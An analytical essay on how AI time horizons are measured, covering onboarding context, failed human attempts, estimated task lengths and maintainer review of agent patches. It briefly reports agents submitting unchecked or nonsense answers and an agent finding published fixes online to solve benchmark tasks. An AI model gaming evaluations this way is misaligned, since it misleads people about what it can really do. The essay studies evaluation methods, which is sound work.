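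The horizons of individual models fit this explanation. For Claude 3 Opus and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon on METR's tasks was more than seven times as long as on SWE-bench Verified. For GPT-4o and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. For o1, the strongest of the six models, it was slightly shorter than on SWE-bench Verified.

About 9 minutes of missing time would be enough to produce the whole gap in growth between SWE-bench Verified and METR's own tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon grew from 0.83 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 51.2 minutes for o1. Adding 9 minutes to both gives roughly 10 and 60 minutes, a sixfold increase, which matches what METR found on its own tasks. The contractors took about 29 minutes longer than assigned on the easy tasks, so unfamiliarity with the code could account for the entire difference. This is a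 rough check, since a proper one would re-rate every task and refit the curves.

Part of the error also comes from how Kwa and colleagues assigned the times. The annotators had only sorted the tasks into broad time categories, and the researchers gave every task in a category the geometric mean of that category's limits. For fixes of under 15 minutes, they used one minute as the lower limit, which gives √(1 × 15) ≈ 3.9 minutes. A lower limit of five minutes would have given 8.7 minutes. But three of the four easy tasks took the contractors more than 15 minutes, so no value inside the category would have matched the times for those three.

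### Spreading the cost of learning a project

Maintainers also had to learn the code at some point, but they did so before anyone started the clock. Suppose that learning a project takes O hours, that someone who knows it can do each task in w hours, and that they do n tasks before leaving. The time per task is then

w + O/n.

If learning adds the roughly 80 minutes that METR's contractors needed, someone who does one five-minute fix and leaves spends about 85 minutes in total. Someone who does 50 such fixes spends an average of 5 + 80/50 = 6.6 minutes on each. The time per fix differs almost 13-fold for the same person, code and bug, depending on how many fixes the learning time is spread over.

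In those 80 minutes, however, the contractors learned only enough for one small fix, and learning a whole project takes far longer. Kwa and colleagues cite a human resources magazine for the claim that onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year, though employees often start to do useful work midway. If a month of onboarding (167 hours) is spread over 50 fixes, each fix takes 5 minutes of work plus 3 hours and 20 minutes of onboarding, which is more than twice the contractors' time. The month saves time overall only after about 125 fixes that would each have taken a newcomer 80 extra minutes.

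A contractor's time therefore measures how long one job takes a newcomer, including the learning. A maintainer's five minutes is how long one more job takes someone who has already done that learning, as if n were infinite. The average time an employer pays for per task lies between the two and depends on how long people stay.

The formula also simplifies real work. People learn a project mostly by working on it, so their first few tasks are partly onboarding. Because code and colleagues change, some of O recurs every year.

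For a single task by a newcomer, the formula implies a slowdown of 1 + O/w. With O fixed at 80 minutes, the slowdown is 17-fold for a five-minute fix, fivefold for a 20-minute fix and 3% for a 40-hour project. Because the slowdown shrinks as tasks get longer, ignoring context can distort the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. A 40-hour project surely requires more background than a five-minute fix, so 3% is too low, but METR's issues provide no measurement for work of that length. The slowdown factors of 5 and 18 come from fixes that took insiders 5 to 20 minutes, so dividing a horizon of one working week by either factor would not give a reliable estimate of an insider's hours.

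A long enough task includes time to learn the project. This is one reason Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as the target of their forecast. New employees begin to finish onboarding and become productive after about a month, so an AI with that horizon could learn the context as an employee does and then do work that depends on it. Until then, an agent that starts every task with an empty memory incurs O each time, unless someone gives it the information in advance.

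### The context overhang

In 2025, the machine learning researcher Samuel Albanie predicted that giving agents this information would push time horizons well above METR's trend, with a rise that would be sharp at first and smoother later. Albanie called the unused information a "context overhang". Each of the argument's four premises has a weak point.

The argument starts from the claim that onboarding helps people a great deal on tasks that need context. Albanie treats METR's 5-to-18-fold range as roughly a tenfold advantage and attributes most of it to what the maintainers had already learned. The evidence is four short fixes, and Albanie acknowledges that METR's employees had also passed a selection process that favors people good at such work. If learning the context adds something closer to a fixed number of minutes than a constant factor, the advantage is far below tenfold on tasks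 of several days, where Albanie expected it to matter most.

Albanie then argues that models can read much faster than people but don't get the information new employees get. Agents in METR's tests had no access to chat threads between developers, emails, future plans, meeting transcripts, the history of commands on the same server, or the code of every library the project depended on. Companies store much of this in forms made for people, and giving it to an agent creates security risks. Albanie expects the economic benefits to overcome both obstacles.

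But a lot of what insiders know isn't stored anywhere. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives the example of emails one of its researchers received. Answering a message about a possible job would require knowing whether the researcher was interested, and following up on a conversation about a project would require knowing what the two people had said. It's easy to give an AI access to a calendar, but recording everyday conversations would require new infrastructure, people's acceptance, and solutions to privacy and security problems. Preferences are even harder to record, because the person may not have put them into words.

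Agents have meanwhile begun to use some of the recorded information. *CodeScout* (2026), a paper on training agents to search code, reprints the default instructions for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They tell the agent to keep a file of insights about each repository, which the software loads at the start of every conversation. In the formula, this raises n above 1. The file doesn't help on a benchmark that presents each task in isolation, because it is empty every time.

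### What agents do with project history

The third premise is that agents with the same information as employees would get at least most of the benefit that employees get from onboarding, and perhaps more. No person can keep 100 code repositories and 10,000 emails in mind, but Albanie saw no reason why a model couldn't. At the time, this was a conjecture. Several groups have since built tools that give coding agents a project's history. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) lets an agent search past changes and linked issues, with the stated aim of closing the gap between agents without memory and experienced developers. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) turns past pull requests into cards that record the reason for a change and its solution, and links related cards. The same memory improved several agents' results on bug fixes and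 new features without retraining the models.

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of the premise. The researchers matched tasks from SWE-bench Verified with earlier changes to the same projects and turned those changes into tasks too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through 3 to 35 of the earlier tasks in chronological order. It then attempted the later task with either the complete record of its earlier work or the notes of one of five memory systems.

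The researchers also had to stop the agent from looking up the answers. With open web access and no memory, it solved 93% of 344 tasks, often by finding the published fix. With the relevant sites blocked, it solved 73%.

On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it succeeded 35.3% of the time without memory. The complete record raised this to at most 39.6%, and the best memory system raised it to 42.6%. Memory turned failure into success in 10 to 13% of all attempts, but had the opposite effect in another 5 to 10%. On 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve anyway, the average success rate with a memory system fell from 94% to about 93.5% when the history included unrelated work.

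The researchers read failed attempts and found 115 cases in which memory had visibly misled the agent. Typically, the agent reused an old solution without checking whether it still applied. Its most common mistake was applying an earlier fix to the wrong component or the wrong stage of a process, often after finding the right file. A good maintainer also guesses from past bugs, but notices when the guess is wrong.

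Memory also didn't help much with knowing where to look, which seems to be the most typical kind of insider knowledge. On the 68 tasks the agent never solved without memory, it already found about 74% of the files it had to change, and memory rarely improved on that. Memory helped more with choosing the right lines within a file and writing the right change.

These gains are small next to the contractors' slowdown. An increase from 35.3% to 42.6% raises the odds of success by a factor of 1.36. With β = 1, the horizon would grow by the same factor, which is about 1.6 months of progress at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. With the complete record, the agent took about 34% fewer steps, whereas METR's maintainers needed between a fifth and an eighteenth of the contractors' time. The memory systems, which compress the history into notes, hardly changed the number of steps. Chen and colleagues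 suggest that the notes omit details of the earlier work, such as failed attempts and test results, which the agent then has to rediscover.

The test doesn't refute Albanie, because it used one inexpensive model and a history that contained past coding tasks but none of the chats, plans and priorities on Albanie's list. SWE-bench Verified also leaves out badly specified issues, where a maintainer's background knowledge would help most. But the results show that an agent must be able to judge when information applies, as well as have it. Albanie assumes models can already do this.

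### From high-context tasks to a faster trend

The fourth premise is that many long and economically valuable tasks require a lot of context. Hardly anyone disputes this. METR acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code, and Epoch AI finds such dependencies throughout the economy. But people also have time to learn the context during a long task. Spending two days getting to know a project adds two-thirds to the length of a three-day job but hardly anything to a six-month one. So even when a long task requires a lot of context, someone who already has it can have only a small relative advantage.

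Albanie concludes that METR's trend, which comes from low-context tasks, would be too cautious a forecast for longer tasks if METR kept its task suite representative of real work. Albanie says this conclusion doesn't apply to anyone who reads the trend as a forecast for low-context tasks only. METR's first extension of the suite, TH1.1, didn't meet the condition of representing real work. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the new ones were more HCAST tasks, self-contained like the old ones.

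Horizons grew faster than the original trend, as Albanie had predicted. But neither the original suite nor TH1.1 gave agents any project history to use, so a context overhang can't have caused the acceleration on those tasks.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes work closer to what Albanie had in mind. The models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, but designing one depends partly on knowing which evaluations the staff already have and what they worry about. Newsroom America presents the failure as a weakness in judgment. That may be right, but a talented outsider without this background might also have produced little of use to METR. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give a model METR's internal documents and try again.

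### Comparing insiders with insiders

Albanie expected the low-context trend to understate what AI will soon do. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post, starts from the same observation but argues that the trend could overstate it. Most software development takes place in messy projects that developers have had time to learn, and they use that knowledge to their advantage. Someone who wants to know when AI will automate programming jobs should therefore compare it with people who know the project. METR instead removed context from the tasks so that outsiders and agents would start on equal terms. The post argues that this makes the comparison less like real programming. It recommends using tasks with as much context as an average development job and timing people who are familiar with that context.

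The objection is sound for questions about jobs, and METR accepts much of it when it warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with an employee's day of work. Times from outsiders are easier to defend for tracking progress from one model to the next, because METR can recruit several outsiders for the same task and average their times. A real project may have only two or three people who know it well, and an insider who has fixed a bug once can't provide a second independent time for it. An insider's time would therefore partly reflect who happened to do the work.

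Changing only the people wouldn't make the comparison fair either. In METR's study of its own issues, the maintainers had prior knowledge of the repository that the models lacked, so the maintainers' lead reflects access to information as well as ability. A fair comparison with insiders would have to give the agent the project's history too, as Chen and colleagues did.

The opposite mismatch is becoming more likely as agents gain memory. If METR gave agents a project's history but still timed outsiders, an agent that fixed issue 11 would get credit for a 93-minute task, even though people with the same information fixed it in five minutes.

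## When nobody finishes: failed attempts, time limits and estimates

METR can only time people who finish a task, and many of its baseliners didn't. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, 286 succeeded. On the very short SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 did. A failed attempt has no valid end, so if someone gives up after three hours, we know only that they would have needed longer.

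METR treats failure differently in each of its task sources. For HCAST, it drops the failed attempts and averages the rest. This rule matters most, because most tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST. For SWAA, it dropped whole tasks if more than one baseliner had failed them, which cut the set from 71 tasks to 66. Failed attempts are hardly a problem in RE-Bench, because everyone works for about eight hours and the task time is eight hours whatever they achieve.

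### Why METR drops failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues give a practical reason and a principled one for not making full use of failed attempts. The practical reason is that they would need to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent on it. That would take many more attempts than METR has, which is typically about four per task according to Nguyen and Fithian.

The principled reason is that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the right expertise. Others gave up for no clear reason, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored.

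The pay scheme made this worse. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners, and it encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. Someone who was stuck could therefore expect to earn more by making a quick guess, or by quitting and starting another task. The scheme suited METR's aim of getting as many successful attempts as possible, but when METR reviewed the attempts, it found that people had given up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

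AI agents also give up, which weakens the principled reason for excluding failed human attempts. Kwa and colleagues classified 16 of 32 failed runs by o1 as premature abandonment, meaning that the agent stopped midway and submitted nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. For an older version of GPT-4, the figure was 8 of 31. METR counts these runs against the agent but leaves out a contractor's attempt that ends the same way. One defense is that an agent has no better-paid task to move on to, so its quitting is better evidence of its abilities. But some tasks may lead both people and agents to answer too early, and for those tasks excluding the failed human attempts makes the human times too short.

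Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this problem for tasks that involve guessing. Suppose a task has four possible answers and takes four hours to work out. Four people do the work and get it right. Eight others guess after ten minutes, and two of them are right. The six wrong guesses are excluded, and the geometric mean of the six successful times is 83 minutes, although working out the answer takes four hours.

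### What the failures would add

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 3 and 5 hours, and METR stops the other two after 8 hours. If METR drops the failures, the task time is √(3 × 5) = 3.9 hours.

But the other two people each worked for 8 hours without finishing. Even if both were seconds away from a solution, the geometric mean of all four times would be

(3 × 5 × 8 × 8)^(1/4) = 5.6 hours.

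This is a minimum. If they had needed 12 and 20 hours, the result would be 7.7 hours.

Statisticians call the two 8s censored observations, because the true values lie somewhere above them. Survival analysis, the standard set of methods for such data, takes its name from medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. It looks for the distribution of times that makes all the results, finished and unfinished, as probable as possible. In the example, it maximizes

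L = f(3) × f(5) × S(8) × S(8),

where f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t and S(t) is the probability of still being at work at time t.

Kwa and colleagues found that baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Fitting a log-normal distribution to the four results gives a median of 7.3 hours, almost twice the 3.9 hours under METR's rule. This estimate is very uncertain because it uses only four people, and a different distribution would give a different answer. But an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks like this one would have a time horizon of about four hours or more than seven, depending on how METR counts the two people who didn't finish.

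The effect on METR's actual data seems to be smaller. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa agrees that survival analysis would lengthen the task times, but defends leaving out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

### When a lower bound misleads

Survival analysis assumes that people who stop at a given moment would have needed about as much extra time as those who carry on. A fixed time limit satisfies this assumption because it stops everyone who is still working, but quitting may violate it.

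Suppose the two people in the example had given up after 1 hour, instead of working until METR stopped them after 8. The fitted median would then be 3.9 hours again, because the method assumes they would have finished much like the other two. Whether this is right depends on why they quit:

- If they quit because of a phone call, the assumption holds and 3.9 hours is a fair estimate.
- If they quit because they could see that the task would take them 20 hours, the estimate is far too low. The geometric mean of 3, 5, 20 and 20 is 8.8 hours.
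- If they lacked the expertise and would never have finished, they have no completion time to estimate. The task time should describe a skilled person, so dropping them is correct.

The assumption fails when people quit because they expect a task to take long, and METR's pay scheme gave them a reason to do so. Quitting out of boredom can violate it too, since a person who has been stuck for two hours is more likely to be bored than one who is making progress. On the other hand, someone who lacks the expertise but keeps working until the time limit would make the task look longer than it is for a suitable person. METR's objection to survival analysis is therefore reasonable. But dropping all failures assumes that none of them carries information about the task's length, which is hard to believe when about half of the attempts failed.

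### The eight-hour limit

METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by abstractapplic, discusses the consequences of this limit. One task might take people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. If METR has successful baselines for both, it will give them about the same task time.

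People can only succeed on either task if they need less than eight hours, and within that range the two tasks look identical.

| | 1–10 hours | 1–100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish within 8 hours | 78% | 7% |
| Geometric mean of those who finish | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Geometric mean without a time limit | 4.8 hours | 38.5 hours |

The tasks differ in the share of people who fail, but METR's rule doesn't account for this difference. With four attempts, there is about a 25% chance that anyone finishes the longer task. If nobody does, METR has no time from a successful attempt and has to estimate one.

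Real tasks don't have such tidy distributions, but METR accepts the general point. According to Kwa and colleagues, the bias is greatest on longer tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. They are less confident in the ratings of these tasks and expect that the ratings may be too low. If so, METR gives too little credit to models that solve long tasks, and may be underestimating how quickly models improve.

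### A human time horizon of 1.5 hours

Kwa and colleagues also used the failures to calculate a time horizon for people. They treated the baseliners like an AI agent, counting each attempt as a success or failure and fitting the same kind of curve. The resulting horizon was about 1.5 hours. On one natural interpretation, a person who has x hours should have a time horizon of x hours, so one would expect about eight hours here, since METR paid for up to eight.

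Kwa and colleagues say this human figure isn't directly comparable with the horizons of models, and they think it is artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. Taken literally, it would mean that AI models overtook skilled professionals long ago. o3's horizon of 110 minutes, from the same paper, is longer, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is eight times as long.

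The pay scheme is probably not the only cause. In the example with four people, everyone worked until they finished or reached the limit, and nobody quit for a bonus elsewhere. Half of them still failed a task that METR would rate at 3.9 hours. If all tasks were like this, the human time horizon would be 3.9 hours, even though everyone had eight hours to work. Dropping failures shortens the task times, which also shortens a human horizon measured against them.

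RE-Bench largely avoids this problem. Its success threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of them should reach it, unless the scores are heavily skewed. A person given eight hours then has about a 50% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task, as the natural interpretation requires. However, the baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold above what people would achieve without them.

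### Measuring where the curves cross

The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human failures more. It proposes comparing models with people at each task length instead of with a fixed success rate such as 50%. People also become less reliable on longer tasks, so a fixed rate may require more of a model than people achieve. The proposed metric is the longest task length up to which the model is more reliable than the baseliners.

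This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and it suggested that models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. The post acknowledges that METR's human data is imperfect but argues that comparing models with it is more principled than using a fixed threshold.

The trouble is that the crossing point is extremely sensitive to the human curve. With h_a and β_a for the agent and h_p and β_p for people, the curves cross where

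β_a(log h_a − log t) = β_p(log h_p − log t),

which gives

log t = (β_a log h_a − β_p log h_p) / (β_a − β_p).

If the two curves are almost equally steep, the denominator is close to zero and small changes in the data move the crossing point enormously. For example, if an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and β = 0.6, and people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and β = 0.5, the curves cross at about 540 hours. If better-motivated people had a horizon of 3 hours with the same β, the crossing would fall to 17 hours, so doubling the human horizon divides the result by 32. If the human horizon stayed at 1.5 hours but the agent's β were 0.55, the curves would cross at about 73,000 hours.

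Something like this happened with real models. A follow-up discussion is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That horizon is more than 800,000 years. The discussion also reports that if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which models reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

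A metric that can be either half an hour or most of a million years isn't useful for describing a particular model. The longest tasks in the original suite take about 30 hours, so a crossing point far beyond that comes from extrapolating both curves beyond the data. If the pay scheme tempted people to quit mostly on long tasks, their success curve falls too steeply, which makes it more similar to the agent's curve and pushes the crossing point further out.

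The date of human-level performance is more stable, but it only marks when models overtake these contractors under this pay scheme. Both curves also still depend on task times from only the people who succeeded. The comparison would be much more informative if the baseliners' pay rewarded them for persisting, and the follow-up also calls for better human baselines.

### How METR estimates a task time

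If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it estimates one. According to Kwa and colleagues, the estimates draw on similar tasks with successful baselines and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone tries a task without following the strict baseline rules. METR also mentions estimates by human experts.

These estimates have some basis in real work, because METR had at least one person complete every task to confirm that it was possible. But many of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so it left their times out of the baselines.

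An estimate can therefore mix several conventions. A staff member who tests a task may know more about it than a contractor, and may not count time spent reading the instructions. An estimate based on similar tasks relies on the times of people who succeeded, which are biased towards short times. In a March 2026 note, METR describes each task length as either an observed human time or an estimate, and the fitted curve uses both in the same way.

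abstractapplic's own task shows what can go wrong. Nobody completed it under baseline conditions, so METR's main source was the number of hours reported by a playtester, whom abstractapplic had to recruit and manage. Both of them got more money if the number was higher. abstractapplic reports having been completely honest and trusts the playtester, but is uneasy about an arrangement that rewards exaggeration.

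METR's dataset lists the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of these figures must be wrong. An agent that solved the easy version and failed the hard one would appear able to do an 18-hour task but not a 10-hour one.

It's unclear whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified were far too low for easy tasks, but that comparison included no tasks that take days. The payments in abstractapplic's case would tend to make estimates too high, while leaving out failed attempts makes measured times too low.

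If both biases are present, progress looks faster than it is when models move from measured tasks to estimated ones. Suppose METR rates one task at 4 hours from successful baselines when it really takes 6, and estimates another at 20 hours when it takes 15. A model that improves from the first to the second appears to have progressed 5-fold, but the real difference is 2.5-fold, so the chart would show one doubling too many. If the estimates are too low, the error goes the other way. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that this could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

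abstractapplic tested the effect by repeating METR's analysis without the estimated tasks. To abstractapplic's surprise, the trend hardly changed. METR might have been good at correcting the estimates, or the estimated tasks might have been so hard that no model solved them, in which case their exact length made little difference to the curves. abstractapplic warned that the errors might matter more for the next year's agents.

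Agents have since begun to solve these tasks. The dataset Cotra describes contains 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Whether such a task takes 10 hours or 18 now directly affects the horizon, so abstractapplic's result for the models of early 2025 is no longer very reassuring.

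Other researchers have used language models to estimate the human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* did this for another machine learning benchmark and found that horizons doubled roughly every five months, fairly close to METR's original seven. The post cautions that one pattern in its data could be an artifact of the estimates. The similar doubling time also doesn't confirm the estimates, since it would be the same if they were all off by the same factor.

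### The long tasks in TH1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which announced the larger suite in January 2026, gives the number of long tasks with measured times. Nguyen and Fithian give the share of all tasks whose time comes from an expert.

| | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks with estimated times | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
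| Of these, with measured times | 6 | 5 |
| Of these, with estimated times | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number with measured human times fell by one. It also revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks kept from the original suite.

Even the five measured times may not come from anyone working longer than eight hours. The original suite had six long tasks with measured times and about as many RE-Bench tasks, which are rated at eight hours because that is their time limit. If the two groups are mostly the same tasks, METR has hardly any measured times above eight hours. This wouldn't be surprising, since METR paid people for only eight hours per task.

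Adding long tasks made the results look more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon in the original suite to 2.3 times in TH1.1. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs while keeping the human times fixed. More tasks therefore narrow the interval, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the time estimates for long tasks are all too high or too low.

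Cost is a major reason for the missing times. One of the METR paper's authors told abstractapplic that the group had already spent over $150,000 on baselining and wished it had baselines for every task. If that sum paid for the 2,529 hours in the paper, an hour cost about $60. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would then cost around $9,500, and four attempts at a task that takes one working month would cost around $40,000. If half the attempts fail, as on HCAST and RE-Bench, each successful time costs as much as two attempts. METR would also have to find skilled professionals who can spend a month on a test.

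### What an estimate for a week-long task assumes

The best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, five times the eight hours METR paid for in its earlier suites. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite. That description doesn't specify the start, finish or prior knowledge the estimates assume.

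For a week-long task, the choice of start probably matters least. The SWE-bench Verified annotators left out the time spent getting to know the code. If that time made up four hours of a 40-hour estimate, leaving it out would shorten the estimate by only 10%.

Assumptions about prior knowledge could make a larger difference. An expert who has built something similar before might need two days for a project that takes another expert a week. METR at least knows who did the work in a timed baseline, but an estimator has to imagine the person, and two estimators may imagine different people.

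The finish is harder to imagine for an open-ended task than for one with an automatic test. Someone can estimate how long it takes to make a program pass 200 tests, but the time needed to write a good analysis depends on how good it has to be.

An estimator must also decide how to treat people who would fail. "How long would this take a skilled person?" could mean the typical time among those who succeed, which is what METR's measured times represent, or the typical time if everyone worked until they finished. In the example with four people, these times were 3.9 and 7.3 hours. The gap is likely to be wider for a week-long task, because more people would give up.

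## When the work counts as finished

A piece of work can end when the worker submits it, when it passes an automatic test, when a person responsible for it accepts it, or when it has held up in use. These moments can be months apart. A programmer might submit a bug fix at two o'clock and see the tests pass five minutes later. The next day a maintainer asks for clearer documentation and then merges the fix. Two months later a user discovers that it fails on large files. Measuring how long the fix took and judging whether an AI could have done it both require choosing one of these moments, and the two choices don't always match.

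### Fixed quality and fixed time

HCAST times people until they submit their work, and counts that time only if the work scores high enough on an automatic test. RE-Bench ends the work at an eight-hour limit and uses the average human score as the standard for agents. Neither benchmark required anyone to accept the work or use it afterwards.

HCAST sets the quality the work must reach and measures how long people take to reach it, while RE-Bench sets a time limit and measures the quality of the work people produce within it. The two methods can give very different numbers when people differ in speed.

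Suppose a task is to make a program faster, and a person's score after t hours is t / (t + a), which rises quickly at first and then flattens. After eight hours, a fast worker with a = 0.9 scores 90% and a slow worker with a = 8 scores 50%, so their average is 70%.

- With RE-Bench's rule, the bar is 70% and the task time is 8 hours.
- With HCAST's rule and the same bar, the fast worker reaches 70% after 2.1 hours and stops. The slow worker would need 18.7 hours, hits METR's eight-hour limit and fails. METR drops the failure, so the task time is 2.1 hours.

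An agent that scores 70% would get credit for an eight-hour task or a two-hour task, depending on the rule. Most of the gap comes from HCAST's time limit, which excludes the slow worker. Without the limit, HCAST's rule would give 6.3 hours, which is still less than eight.

Each rule suits some kinds of work. A bug fix has a natural end, but speeding up a program doesn't, because it can always run a little faster. For work like that, a target score has to set the end, and the choice of target can be fairly arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues list an eight-hour task that aims for a 30-fold speedup. Someone who gets to 25-fold after five hours hasn't reached the target, even though a client might be satisfied with that speedup.

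Ending a task after a fixed time can overstate an agent's time horizon. If people's scores stop improving after two hours, their average score at eight hours is the same as at two, but an agent that matches it still gets credit for eight hours of work.

### What a speed bonus does to checking

Before submitting, a careful person rereads the work and tries a few unusual inputs. Under METR's speed bonus, this checking could cost baseliners money.

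Suppose a baseliner has a solution after 60 minutes that is 80% likely to be right, and another 20 minutes of checking would raise that to 95%. If everyone checks, the task time is 80 minutes. If the bonus leads everyone to skip the check, more people fail, but METR drops the failures and records 60 minutes, a quarter less.

Agents get no such bonus, and the time they take isn't used to calculate the horizon. They can keep checking their work until their budget runs out. The human times may therefore reflect faster and riskier work than METR asks of the agents, which would make the measured horizons too short. It is unknown how much checking the baseliners skipped.

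On these tasks, neither people nor agents gain anything from quality that the score ignores. A baseliner who spends half an hour on readable code and good documentation only gets a slower time. People and agents have to meet the same standard, so HCAST's comparison is fair in that important respect. But it is misleading to read the hours as the time it takes to produce work that a colleague would accept.

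### Passing the tests without being mergeable

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on the same tasks. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and 4 hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried all 18 without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

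The agent passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). This is about what its time horizon of roughly an hour would suggest. With a time horizon h of 60 minutes and a task length t of 78 minutes, the simplified curve p = h / (h + t) gives 60 / (60 + 78) = 43%. METR concluded that the core of these issues was no harder for the agent than HCAST tasks of similar length.

METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none were ready to merge without substantial extra work, not even the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses such as code that would be hard to maintain. One of the four had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

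Four submissions is a very small sample, and David Rein of METR advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The two projects also have unusually high standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them. In a small private project, some of the submissions might have been good enough.

The study also shows how easily people and AI agents can be held to different standards. The maintainers took 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to write code with tests, documentation and formatting that the project could use, whereas the agent's 38% success rate counts any code that works. Combining these numbers credits the agent with work it didn't do. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a test-passing submission up to the project's standard, a third of the maintainers' time. If the working code took the other 52 minutes, the mismatch overstates the length of the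 task by a factor of 1.5.

Even when a study starts from accepted work, its time estimates may leave out some of the time that went into that work. Epoch AI took 7,524 merged changes from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer working without AI would need to reproduce each one. These estimates cover only reproducing the final change, so they exclude time spent deciding what to change or working on versions that were never merged.

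### Maintainers as judges

The 2025 reviewers were METR's own staff. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

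METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so 100% means that maintainers accepted a model's patches as often as the human ones.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did (standard error 2.7 points). This held in all three projects. Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

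METR then calculated time horizons with each standard, using the same human times for both.

| Model | Horizon with automatic tests | Horizon with maintainers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

What counts as finished also changes how the models rank. GPT-5 ranks second when the work only has to pass the tests, but ties for last when maintainers judge it, because they found its code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

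METR says the tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold. It is confident that the overstatement is large but not about the exact horizons, because most SWE-bench Verified tasks have similar lengths and the curve has to extend beyond them. It draws no firm conclusion about whether the tests also overstate growth. Success rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release.

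### Does failing review mean a shorter horizon?

It is tempting to conclude that a model with a 50-minute horizon "really" has one of 8 minutes. There are three problems with this.

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, so a model exactly as good as the people who wrote them would have had only 68% of its patches accepted. METR adjusted the success rates for this, but its description of the horizon calculation mentions no such adjustment. If there was none, a model needed 0.50 / 0.68 = 74% of the human acceptance rate to reach the 50% threshold. On the simplified curve, a model reaches 74% on tasks that are 0.36 times as long as its 50% horizon, so an 8-minute horizon would become 8 / 0.36 = 22 minutes. The correction would be larger with a flatter curve.

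People also take longer to meet a stricter standard. METR kept the human times the same and changed only what the models had to achieve. Those times are the SWE-bench annotators' estimates for solving the issue, and it isn't clear how polished a solution they had in mind. They may have been thinking of code that merely works. If so, and if acceptable code takes 1.5 times as long, as in the rough figures from 2025, every task time and every horizon in the right-hand column should be 1.5 times as long, and the 22 minutes would become 33.

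I wouldn't put much weight on 33 minutes, which rests on a convenient curve and four patches from other projects.

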